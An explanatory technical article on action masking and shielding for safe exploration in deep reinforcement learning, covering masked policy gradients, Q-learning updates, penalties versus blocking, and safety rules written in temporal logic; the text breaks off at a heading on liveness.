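# Action Masking and Shielding for Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning

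## Unsafe actions in reinforcement learning and ways to prevent them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in neural networks. Engineers used it to build the Go program AlphaGo and have since applied it to robots, vehicles and communication networks. Outside a simulator, some of the actions an agent tries do damage. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while keeping harmful actions rare or absent during training. Action masking and shielding are closely related ways to do this. An action mask is a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden in the current state, and the agent can choose only from the allowed ones. A shield uses a written safety rule and a model of how the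 environment responds to restrict or replace the agent's actions.

### Learning by trial and error

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards

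G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, to take an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The agent usually does not know P or r beforehand. It has to explore, which means taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

In many systems a neural network represents the policy. The network takes in the state and puts out one score per action, the logit z(a). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

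π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summing over all actions b.

Logits of 2, 1 and −3 give probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every action has some chance of being chosen. An action mask changes the distribution so that forbidden actions have a probability of exactly zero.

Policy-gradient methods change the network's weights so that actions that turned out well become more probable. Many of them train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from each state. An action's advantage A is the amount by which it beats that estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. It takes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

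min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. (The width of 0.2 is a setting; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses it in the book's sample code.) Suppose an action with a probability of 10% did better than expected. The objective stops rising once the new probability passes 12%, so the update gains nothing by pushing further.

Q-learning works differently. It has no separate policy network and instead learns a function Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects its estimate:

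Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is a step size and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest Q. To keep exploring, it often follows the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε. The deep Q-network (DQN) is the version with a neural network in place of a table. PPO learns from fresh experience of its current policy, whereas Q-learning can also reuse old records.

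### Why the trials do harm

With both kinds of method, the agent learns about an action by taking it, so it cannot learn that falling down the stairs is bad until it has fallen and received the reward. The proof that tabular Q-learning converges to the right values even assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, including disastrous ones.

An ε-greedy agent continues to have accidents even after it learns which actions are unsafe, because it still chooses some actions at random. For example, a robot with four actions and ε = 0.1 has a 0.025 probability of randomly picking any particular action at each step. If it passes the top of a staircase 1,000 times, it will steer over the edge about 25 times, even with perfect Q-values. Practitioners lower ε over time, which prevents later accidents but not the early ones.

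Accepting the damage during training, or training in a simulator, does not guarantee a safe policy at the end. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) gives two reasons. The designer may have overlooked something in the reward, in which case the agent finds unsafe behaviour that scores well. Even with a correct reward, trained agents struggle in states unlike those they met in training. In addition, the objective is an average, which can be high even if the policy occasionally causes a disaster.

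In a small experiment from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. The agent without a shield reached a reasonable, stable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

### Infeasible and unsafe actions

An action may need to be removed because it is infeasible or because it is unsafe. An infeasible action's preconditions do not hold in the current state, as when a robot arm tries to pick up a cup while its gripper is full. An unsafe action can be carried out but breaks a safety rule, as when a wheeled robot drives forward at the top of a staircase. Trying an infeasible action usually wastes a step, while trying an unsafe one may destroy the robot. Pranger and Könighofer separate the two by first defining the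 set of actions available in a state and then having the shield select the safe ones from that set.

The distinction between feasibility and safety matters because checking them requires different knowledge. Feasibility depends only on the present state, so a list of preconditions is enough. Safety can depend on what happens much later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and must slow down long before the edge, when there is nothing abnormal to detect. An action is therefore unsafe if it breaks the safety rule now or makes a later breach unavoidable, and a system has to look ahead to recognise the second case.

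### Penalise, constrain or block

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) sorts ways to prevent unsafe actions into three groups: changing the reward, adding a separate cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at run time.

A penalty is the easiest safeguard to add. The designer subtracts 100 points for a collision, for example, and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Bista warns that an agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the penalty is badly scaled, or if its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. Suppose a shortcut past the stairs saves time worth 3 points but carries a 2% risk of a fall, which is also penalized by 100 points. The expected penalty is only 2 points, so the agent still gains by taking the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 would deter it here, but not from a shortcut that saves the same time with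 a 0.1% risk. Very large penalties can also interfere with learning. In a grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the agent with large penalties and no shield never reached the maximum reward that the other agents reached. Penalties also can't guarantee safety during training, because the agent has to incur a penalty to learn about it.

The second remedy keeps harm out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. In a constrained Markov decision process each action has a reward and also a cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise the expected return J(π) among policies whose expected discounted cost C(π) stays within a budget d. Lagrangian methods, the usual way to solve this, maximise

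J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and adjust the multiplier λ as they go: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)). While costs exceed the budget, λ rises. For a fixed λ this is the same as a penalty of λ per unit of cost, so the method amounts to a penalty that sets its own size. That solves the scaling problem. It does not prevent violations while λ is still adjusting, and *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a shielding method for this same setting, notes that Lagrangian approaches give no formal guarantee for the final policy either.

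Constraint violations can be frequent during training. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with the classical multiplier update on two simulated vehicle tasks. Violations took up 68% of training on one task and 81% on the other, with a spread of about 19 percentage points either way. Their own update rule, which estimates and cancels disturbances, lowered the figures to 42% and 47%. These percentages measure costs above the budget, not individual crashes. The formulation also limits only the cost, so a policy can stay within a positive budget and still crash occasionally. A budget of zero would rule this out in theory, but the agent would still have to learn by trial and error which actions incur a cost.

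Blocking unsafe actions gives a stronger guarantee than penalizing them, because from the first training step the agent cannot execute an action that the shield classifies as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues used DQN to train a simulated car to drive around a block, with and without a shield. Each crash led to a penalty and a restart. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Penalties worked better in a delivery-drone task that Könighofer and colleagues ran. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but it collided during training and the shielded agent did not.

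Blocking unsafe actions requires someone to supply knowledge about the environment. Krasowski and colleagues note that penalties and budgets are attractive where unsafe actions cause no major damage, because they need no such knowledge. Blocking can also reduce performance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that cautious exploration may keep the agent from discovering a faster route, or even a safer one. A cost budget seems the natural tool for an average quantity such as latency, but only blocking is a serious candidate for a rule that has to hold from the first day of training.

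The idea of blocking unsafe actions is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham published a theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller can disable certain actions of the controllers below it. Computer scientists working on runtime enforcement developed a related approach that corrects a program's behaviour while it runs. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2017, and Fulton and Platzer independently published a similar method in 2018 that relies on a theorem prover. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement-learning researchers have made little use of shielding, mainly because convenient software is lacking.

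### The four parts of a blocking system

For example, a cleaning robot might be moving along a corridor toward a descending staircase. Its speed is a whole number of floor tiles per time step, at most 3. In each step it can speed up by one, hold its speed or brake by one, and then it moves at the new speed. It is now moving at speed 2, with four free tiles before the top stair.

The first part of the system, the grounding function, turns the robot's camera image and other sensor readings into propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as "four tiles are free" and "the speed is 2". Doing this for images is a hard problem in itself.

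The second part is the safety specification, which here is "the robot never goes past the top stair". Engineers would usually write this in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually.

The third component is the environment model, which the system uses to look ahead. If the robot speeds up, it moves three tiles and has one left. A check of only the next state would allow this action, because the robot is still on the floor. But at speed 3, even if the robot brakes immediately, it moves two more tiles and goes over the edge. If it holds its speed instead, it has two tiles left and can stop by braking twice, with one tile to spare. Braking immediately is also safe.

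The last part is the filter on actions. In pre-shielding, the filter gives the agent the list "hold, brake" before the agent chooses. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and if it chooses "speed up", the filter replaces that with "hold" or "brake".

The agent's neural network appears nowhere in this reasoning, which is why the guarantee can hold for an untrained agent. It depends on the four parts instead, and a fault in any one of them is enough to undo it:

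- **Grounding.** Suppose the camera system reports six free tiles when there are four. Speeding up then appears to leave three tiles, exactly enough to stop from speed 3, and the filter lets the robot go over the edge. Könighofer and colleagues make the general point that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.
- **Specification.** The rule mentions stairs. A robot that runs into a child has not broken it.
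- **Model.** Suppose the robot holds its speed, brakes on the next step as the filter requires, and the wheels slip on a wet floor. It moves two tiles instead of one and has none left, and the next braking step takes it over. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the model allows. Their model may be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment can do, so a robot on wet floors needs a model in which brakes sometimes fail.
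- **Filter.** Every command has to pass through it, after training as well as during it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent trained behind a post-shield may still choose unsafe actions in its final policy, so the shield has to stay on.

The filter's protection also depends on the starting state. If someone switches the system on when the robot is already at speed 3 with one free tile, all three actions end on the stairs, so the filter has no safe action to allow. In such a state, the software of Pranger and Könighofer falls back on the least risky action, but this cannot keep the robot off the stairs.

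## How an action mask changes the policy and its training

An action mask is the easiest filter to attach to a neural network. The mask m(s, a) is 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is forbidden, and the software recomputes it in every state. An oracle mask is one computed from the environment's true state.

### From logits to masked probabilities

A policy network has a fixed number of outputs, so it cannot drop some of them in states with fewer options, as Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, point out. The software leaves the network as it is and replaces the logit of each forbidden action with −∞ before the softmax. The exponential of −∞ is zero, which gives

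π_m(a | s) = m(s, a) exp(z(a)) / Σ m(s, b) exp(z(b)), summing over all actions b.

If three actions have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the mask forbids the first action, only 2.72 and 1 remain in the sum, and the probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The mask redistributes the forbidden action's probability among the other actions in proportion to their original probabilities, so the second action is still 2.7 times as probable as the third.

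Programmers often use a large negative number instead of −∞. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −10⁸ as an example, and a computer rounds the exponential of that to zero. The choice matters only in a stuck state, where the mask forbids every action. With −∞, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns an error value. With −10⁸, all the logits are equal, so the softmax returns equal probabilities and the agent picks a forbidden action at random without warning. An explicit check for this case is worth adding.

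### Why the policy gradient stays valid

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights θ along the gradient of the expected return J:

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ],

where the sum runs over the steps t of an episode and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The formula comes from writing out the probability of a whole episode. That probability is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ, so the others disappear from the gradient. The agent therefore does not need to know the transition function.

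This argument also holds for π_m if π_m is differentiable in θ, and Huang and Ontañón prove that it is. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

The argument holds only if the mask depends on the state alone. If the mask instead forbade the two actions with the lowest logits, a small change in the weights could allow or forbid an action, and the formula would not account for that jump. If the mask depended on something outside the state, such as how often the agent has already used an action, the same state would allow different actions on different visits. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, does this by making the mask itself part of the state.

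With a known mask, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process that has fewer actions in some states. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, call learning with the mask and learning in this smaller process statistically indistinguishable. But the agent can now learn only policies that the mask permits, and the best of these may be worse than the best policy overall. Stappert and colleagues tested this with masks that encode human rules of thumb, for example by allowing only order quantities close to the one a heuristic suggests. Such masks gave considerably better policies for scheduling cars in a paint shop. In managing peak electricity load, where the agent may switch equipment off only a limited number of times, it never learned to control the load without a mask. They also found that overly restrictive masks can worsen results, because the agent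 cannot try better actions that the heuristic misses.

The effect on individual logits is easy to compute. For an allowed action b, the derivative of log π_m(a | s) with respect to z(b) is 1 − π_m(b | s) if b is the action taken and −π_m(b | s) otherwise. For a forbidden action it is zero. Suppose the agent in the example takes the second action and receives a return of 1. The gradients on the three logits are

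- (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090) without the mask,
- (0, 0.269, −0.269) with it.

Because the gradient is zero, the first action's logit gets no updates in states where the action is forbidden, and the network gets no training signal about the prohibition.

### The same mask in sampling and in the update

PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one, so both must be computed over the same set of actions. Suppose the software applies the mask when it samples actions but not when it computes the update. If the agent took the second action with a probability of 0.731 and the unmasked network gives it 0.245, the ratio ρ is 0.34 before the network has changed.

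If the action did better than expected, PPO no longer keeps the update small, because the objective keeps rising until ρ reaches 1.2, which would require the unmasked probability to rise from 0.245 to 0.877. If the action did worse than expected, ρ is already below the lower bound of 0.8, so the objective is flat and the agent learns nothing from the action. Applying the mask both when sampling actions and when computing the update makes ρ start at 1, as it should.

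DeepSeek (2025) ran into this problem when it trained its language model DeepSeek-V3.2 with a related algorithm. Each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A common sampling method, top-p, excludes the least probable tokens, which amounts to a mask. DeepSeek reports that training becomes unstable if the excluded tokens return in the update. It therefore saves the mask from the sampling step and applies it again to the updated policy. This mask must be saved because it depends on the network's own probabilities, so the updated network would produce a different one.

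The SB3-Contrib package provides *Maskable PPO*, which adds action masking to a standard PPO implementation. It supports only discrete actions (continuous ones need other techniques) and doesn't support recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step.

### Masks in Q-learning

In Q-learning, the mask has to apply in three places. The agent picks the allowed action with the highest Q-value when it acts greedily, and it samples only from the allowed actions when it explores at random. The update target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), takes the maximum only over the actions a′ allowed in s′.

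Programmers can easily overlook this last change because the agent behaves safely without it. But the agent never takes forbidden actions, so it never corrects its Q-value estimates for them. Suppose the Q-values in the next state are 5 for a forbidden action and 2 and 1 for two allowed ones. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the unmasked target is 4.95, a return the agent can never get because the action is forbidden, and the masked target is 1.98.

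*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle et al., 2020) shows with a small example that applying the mask only when the agent acts, and not in the Q-update, can lead to the wrong decision. The agent chooses between two routes. The upper route leads through an unsafe state to a return of 3, and its only safe exit gives 1. The lower route is safe and gives 2. Without the mask in the update, the Q-value of the upper route is still 3, so the agent takes it. The mask then blocks the unsafe state, and the agent gets only 1. With the mask in the update, the upper route has a value of 1 and the agent correctly takes the lower one.

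They also compared the masked update with a penalty of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The masked version needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy when there was one tempting unsafe route, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. In a simulated motorway task with rules for safety, keeping right and comfort, they trained several agents on the same 500,000 recorded transitions. The agent that applied the rules only when choosing its actions stayed in its starting lane in all ten training runs. Only the agent with the masked update satisfied every rule at every step, and it also drove fast.

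### Masks against penalties

Masks were in common use before anyone had studied them closely. The programs that played StarCraft II and Dota 2 (which has 1,837,080 possible actions) relied on them, but the publications about these programs described the technique in only a few sentences. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masking with the usual alternative, a penalty for each invalid action.

The experiments used μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent directs a worker to harvest resources. The agent earns 1 point for each pickup and 1 for each delivery. To give an order, it has to select the map cell of the unit it wants to command, and usually only two cells contain a unit it can command. A random guess is right 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, so the agent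 could still make some invalid choices in other parts of an order, such as the direction of a move.

Each agent trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and the penalty was 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point. The table gives the final return, averaged over four runs. Its second column shows the best of the four penalties for each map.

| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask in sampling only | Mask removed after training |
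|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where a penalty of 0.01 led to a return of 40, but a penalty of 1 made the agent stop exploring and led to a return of 0. On the larger maps, most agents trained with a penalty learned to avoid invalid orders but almost never harvested anything. With the mask, the agent found its first reward within the first 0.1% of training on every map.

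In theory a large enough penalty is equivalent to a mask. *VAM* notes that as the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. But the agent still has to find that policy, and in μRTS the largest penalty made the search harder. Reboul and colleagues' explanation is that a penalty mixes an action's validity with its reward. Validity is fixed, so the agent could learn it from a single attempt, but rewards are noisy and need many samples. With the two mixed, the agent has to estimate validity as slowly as it estimates rewards.

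Agents that used the mask only in sampling look nearly as good in the table, and on the smallest map they did better because they learned to cross the map for extra resources. But their policy changed far more from one update to the next. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for agents that used the mask in both sampling and the gradient update. Huang and Ontañón expect masking only in sampling to have more trouble on harder tasks.

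### How unmasked training suppresses actions needed later

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason agents do so badly without masks. In the paper, an action is valid in a state if it is feasible and safe there. Without a mask, training can make an action improbable in states where it is valid before the agent has ever visited those states.

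In one example, a corridor ends at a staircase, where the agent has to choose "descend". Everywhere else in the corridor, "descend" is invalid and wastes a step, so each update there lowers its logit. The same weights also produce the logits at the staircase, so the logit falls there too, and by the time the agent arrives, it almost never tries "descend".

The analysis assumes that each logit is a linear function of a feature vector φ(s), which in a deep network would be the output of the last hidden layer:

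z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a,

with a separate weight vector w_a for each action a. In each visited state, the average policy-gradient update pushes the logit of a by an amount proportional to π(a | s) A(s, a), its probability times its advantage. Suppose a is invalid in every visited state and has a negative advantage there. One step with learning rate η then changes the weights by

Δw_a = −η E[c(s) φ(s)], where c(s) = π(a | s) |A(s, a)|

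and E is the average over visited states. At an unvisited state s*, such as the staircase, the logit falls by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)].

Zabounidis and colleagues state two conditions for suppression:

- **Dominance.** In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- **Feature alignment.** The product φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] is positive, which means that the network represents the unvisited state somewhat like the visited ones.

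Theorem 1 adds up κ over the first T training steps and calls the sum K. If all n actions start with equal probability, then as long as the agent has not visited s*,

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

The proof measures each logit relative to its starting value. The logit of a has fallen by K, so its exponential is e^(−K). The changes in all n logits add up to zero because the advantages average to zero under the policy. Since the exponential function is convex, the n exponentials add up to at least n. The probability of a is therefore at most e^(−K)/n. With 43 actions, K = 5.5 is enough to push this probability below 0.0001.

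The dominance condition is too weak for this proof. An update lowers an action's logit if the action is worse than the policy's average, and an action can be worse than the best one but better than the average. Suppose three equally probable actions have values of 1 (valid and useful), 0 (invalid, with no effect) and −2 (valid but harmful). The average is −1/3, so the invalid action has an advantage of +1/3 and training makes it more probable. The theorem holds if one instead assumes that invalid actions have a negative advantage. This assumption is plausible once the agent has learned to avoid its worst options, but less so at the start of training.

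The bound is exponential in K, but K need not grow steadily with the number of steps, because each κ contains the factor π(a | s), which shrinks as the action becomes rare in the visited states. In the simplest case, with the same features everywhere and a constant advantage, the probability falls roughly as 1/T. This is slower than exponential decay, but still a serious loss for an action the agent needs.

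### Entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation is the standard way to stop the probabilities of some actions from falling close to zero too early in training. It adds a bonus β · H(π) to the objective, where H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally probable. A larger β keeps rare actions in use but also makes the agent act more randomly in every state, which slows learning.

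In the version of March 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues derived a lower limit for the suppressed probability:

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest reward. This limit offers no practical protection. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which they used for two of their three networks, and a largest reward of 1, it is e^(−10,000). The derivation also relies on the bonus acting at s* itself, where the agent has not yet been. The abstract of the conference version, from August 2026, corrects this. Zabounidis and colleagues now describe entropy regularisation as "reactive rather than preventive". It provides no direct update at unvisited states, and it opposes the suppression only after the agent has visited the state and the probability has become small.

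### Measurements in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect in two games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, of which typically 5 to 8 are valid at a time. "Descend" works only when the player is on a ladder leading down and has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Invalid actions have no effect and carry no penalty, so any suppression of them comes only from the wasted steps. MiniHack Corridor-5 has 11 actions, and "open door" is valid only next to a closed door.

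Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 1/43 (about 0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames (game steps). It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, during which the agent could hardly reach the deeper floors. The probability of "open door" fell from 1/11 to below 0.001. Agents trained with a mask gave both actions a probability of roughly 0.5 to 1 where they were valid.

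The suppression wears off once the agent has reached enough staircases by chance to relearn the action's value. The recovery can be abrupt. In one unmasked run, in which the network also had to predict which actions were valid, the probability of "descend" was below 0.001 after 100 million frames and jumped above 0.1 between 125 and 150 million.

The final results differ much less than these probabilities. After a billion frames of Craftax, the largest network had an average return of 43.9 without the mask and 45.6 with it. The gap was wider for the simplest network, which averaged 26.9 without the mask and 30.4 with it. In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game, the returns with and without the mask differed by at most 0.6 points for all three networks, and the largest did slightly better without it. So in these games, leaving out the mask mainly made learning slower. In Corridor-5,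 the largest network needed 84% of its training to reach the maximum return of 1 without a mask and 63% with one.

Such a delay may also explain some of the failures in μRTS. Huang and Ontañón stopped training after 500,000 steps, 1/2,000 of the number used in Craftax, which is too early to distinguish an agent that would have recovered later from one that never would. For a robot or any other system with expensive trials, late recovery is hardly better than none. If a complete mask takes too much work to build, the theory suggests masking first the actions that are essential but rarely valid, because their probability has the most time to fall before the agent needs them.

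### Removing the mask after training

A masked agent learns to choose among allowed actions, but it does not learn when an action is allowed. Training raises the logit of "descend" on a staircase, and because the network uses the same weights in every state, the logit rises elsewhere too. The mask sets the logit's gradient to zero in those other states, so training there does not lower it. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the network of a masked Craftax agent gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. The network's internal features in states where an action was valid also had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher with those in states where it was invalid, so the network barely distinguished the two.

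Removing the oracle mask lowered the average return in Craftax from 45.6 to −0.9, and the two smaller networks also ended at −0.9. Craftax deducts 0.1 points for each point of health lost, so an agent that lost nine health points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. In Corridor-5, the return fell from 0.9–1 to 0.1–0.3.

The loss in μRTS was much smaller. Without the mask, Huang and Ontañón's agents still had a return of 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, far more than most agents trained with penalties. On the largest map, about 150 of up to 200 orders per episode went to cells without a usable unit, but the share that went to usable units was still about 70 times what random guessing would achieve. The worker and the base start in the same place every time, so an agent can learn which cells to select without learning the rule that makes them valid. The mask also covered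 only part of each order, so the agents had to learn from experience how to make the other parts valid.

The Craftax figure probably overstates the damage from removing the mask, because Zabounidis and colleagues replaced it with a classifier's predictions of which actions were valid. The classifier was attached to the network, but these agents had never trained it, and the paper's appendix gives this as the reason for the collapse. The return of −0.9 may therefore show the effect of a useless mask rather than of having no mask. Both experiments still support keeping the mask on after training or having a tested replacement.

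Several groups have tried to teach the network which actions are forbidden. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) adds a term to the training loss so that a DQN agent learns from each forbidden action that the system rejects. The agent then hit the constraints less often during training. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) keeps an external mask for machine breakdowns, which the agent cannot foresee, but teaches the policy network the schedule's fixed rules by applying negative gradients to invalid actions. This could bring suppression back, because it lowers logits through the same shared weights that the mask was protecting. Zabounidis and colleagues instead use a separate classifier to predict the mask, which avoids directly lowering the policy's logits.

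## Writing safety rules in logic

If a mask or shield needs only a few simple checks, ordinary program code is enough to specify which actions it should forbid. Rules in logic take more care to write, but each has an exact meaning, so software can compute its consequences and detect some contradictions between rules. This analysis takes more computation in more expressive logics.

### Preconditions

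The simplest rules concern only the present state. Propositional logic builds them from propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attach one such formula, the precondition, to each action and allow the action only where its formula is true. Their example is Sudoku, where a player may write a number only if it is absent from the row and column. On a 2×2 grid, the precondition for writing 1 in the top-left cell is

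¬(top right is 1) ∧ ¬(bottom left is 1).

The grounding function supplies the truth values, and the mask entry m(s, a) is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Computing the mask takes little work. A 9×9 grid has 729 possible moves, and each requires a comparison with 16 other cells, so the whole mask takes fewer than 12,000 comparisons.

Preconditions check only whether an action is allowed now, so they can permit one that leads to a dead end. If the top-left cell of the 2×2 grid contains 1, the agent may still write 2 in the bottom-right cell, because there is no other 2 in that row or column. The agent can then never fill the top-right cell, which has a 1 in its row and a 2 in its column. An engineer could add a precondition to prevent this dead end, but would have to find all the others by hand too.

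### Linear temporal logic

Many rules concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, describes properties of a trace, the infinite sequence of states and actions that a system goes through. It adds these operators to propositional logic:

- **X p** (next): p holds at the next step.
- **G p** (always, or "globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
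- **F p** (eventually, or "finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- **p U q** (until): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Alshiekh and colleagues use G(r ∨ Xg) as an introductory example. It means "at every step, r is true now or g is true at the next step". If r stands for "the road is clear" and g for "the car is braking", then whenever the road is not clear, the car must be braking at the next step.

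Another of their rules needs memory. A valve lets water into a tank, and to limit wear it has to keep each setting for at least three steps. For closing, the rule is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

This formula means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A second formula, with "open" and "closed" swapped, covers opening. A precondition on the valve's current setting cannot express the rule, because whether the agent may close the valve depends on when the valve opened.

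### From a rule to an automaton

The valve rule is a safety property, which means that every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. "Closed, open, closed" is a bad prefix because the valve was open for only one step. The simplest safety properties are invariants, such as G(level < 100), which a single bad state violates.

Since every breach shows up after finitely many steps, a finite automaton can detect it. An automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each new observation. Software can translate LTL safety formulas into automata, but the one for the valve is small enough to build by hand:

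1. Decide what to remember. The rule depends on the valve's setting and on how long the valve has kept it, and counting beyond three steps makes no difference. This gives six states: O1, O2 and O3 for a valve that has been open for one, two, or at least three steps, and C1, C2 and C3 for a closed one.
2. Add the permitted transitions. Keeping the setting raises the count by one, up to three. Closing the valve in O3 leads to C1, and opening it in C3 leads to O1.
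3. Send every other change of setting to an error state that has no exit.

Suppose the valve has been closed for a long time, so the automaton is in C3. The agent opens the valve (O1) and keeps it open for another step (O2). Closing it now would lead to the error state, so the shield removes "close" from the list of actions. One step later, in O3, the agent may choose either setting.

Checking the next state is enough for the valve rule alone, because keeping the current setting never breaks it. If the tank must not overflow either, the shield must check that there is room for three steps of inflow before it lets the valve open. Shield synthesis therefore combines the automaton with a model of the environment and solves a game between the agent and the environment.

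The agent also needs to observe the automaton's state, because the mask depends on it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the agent the states of both the environment and the shield. The automaton for an invariant has only one state besides the error state, so observing it gives the agent no extra information.

The more steps a rule must track, the more states its automaton needs. A rule that a setting must last N steps needs 2N states, or 7,200 for one hour in steps of one second. Combining rules can multiply their states. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a robot that must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. That rule needs three states, so combining it with the valve rule could require 18.

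For unrestricted LTL, the time to compute a controller grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which this time is polynomial in the number of states, although each additional true-or-false variable doubles that number. GR(1) formulas have the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". Each side may contain starting conditions, rules about single steps, and goals to reach again and again.

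Plain LTL has no numbers, so an engineer has to divide quantities such as the water level into ranges by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir et al., 2024) allows comparisons between numbers inside the formula. In its example, if the input x is below 10, the output y must be above 9 at the next step, and whenever x is at least 10, y must not exceed x. If x was 5 and is now 10, the only whole number allowed for y is 10, so the shield replaces a proposed 11 with 10. The method turns each comparison into a proposition, adds a formula specifying which combinations of truth values are possible, and passes the result to an ordinary LTL tool. It requires a theory of numbers in which an algorithm can decide the formulas that arise. On 13 specifications, computing the final output took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method by Wu and colleagues.

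### Why liveness is harder to enforce

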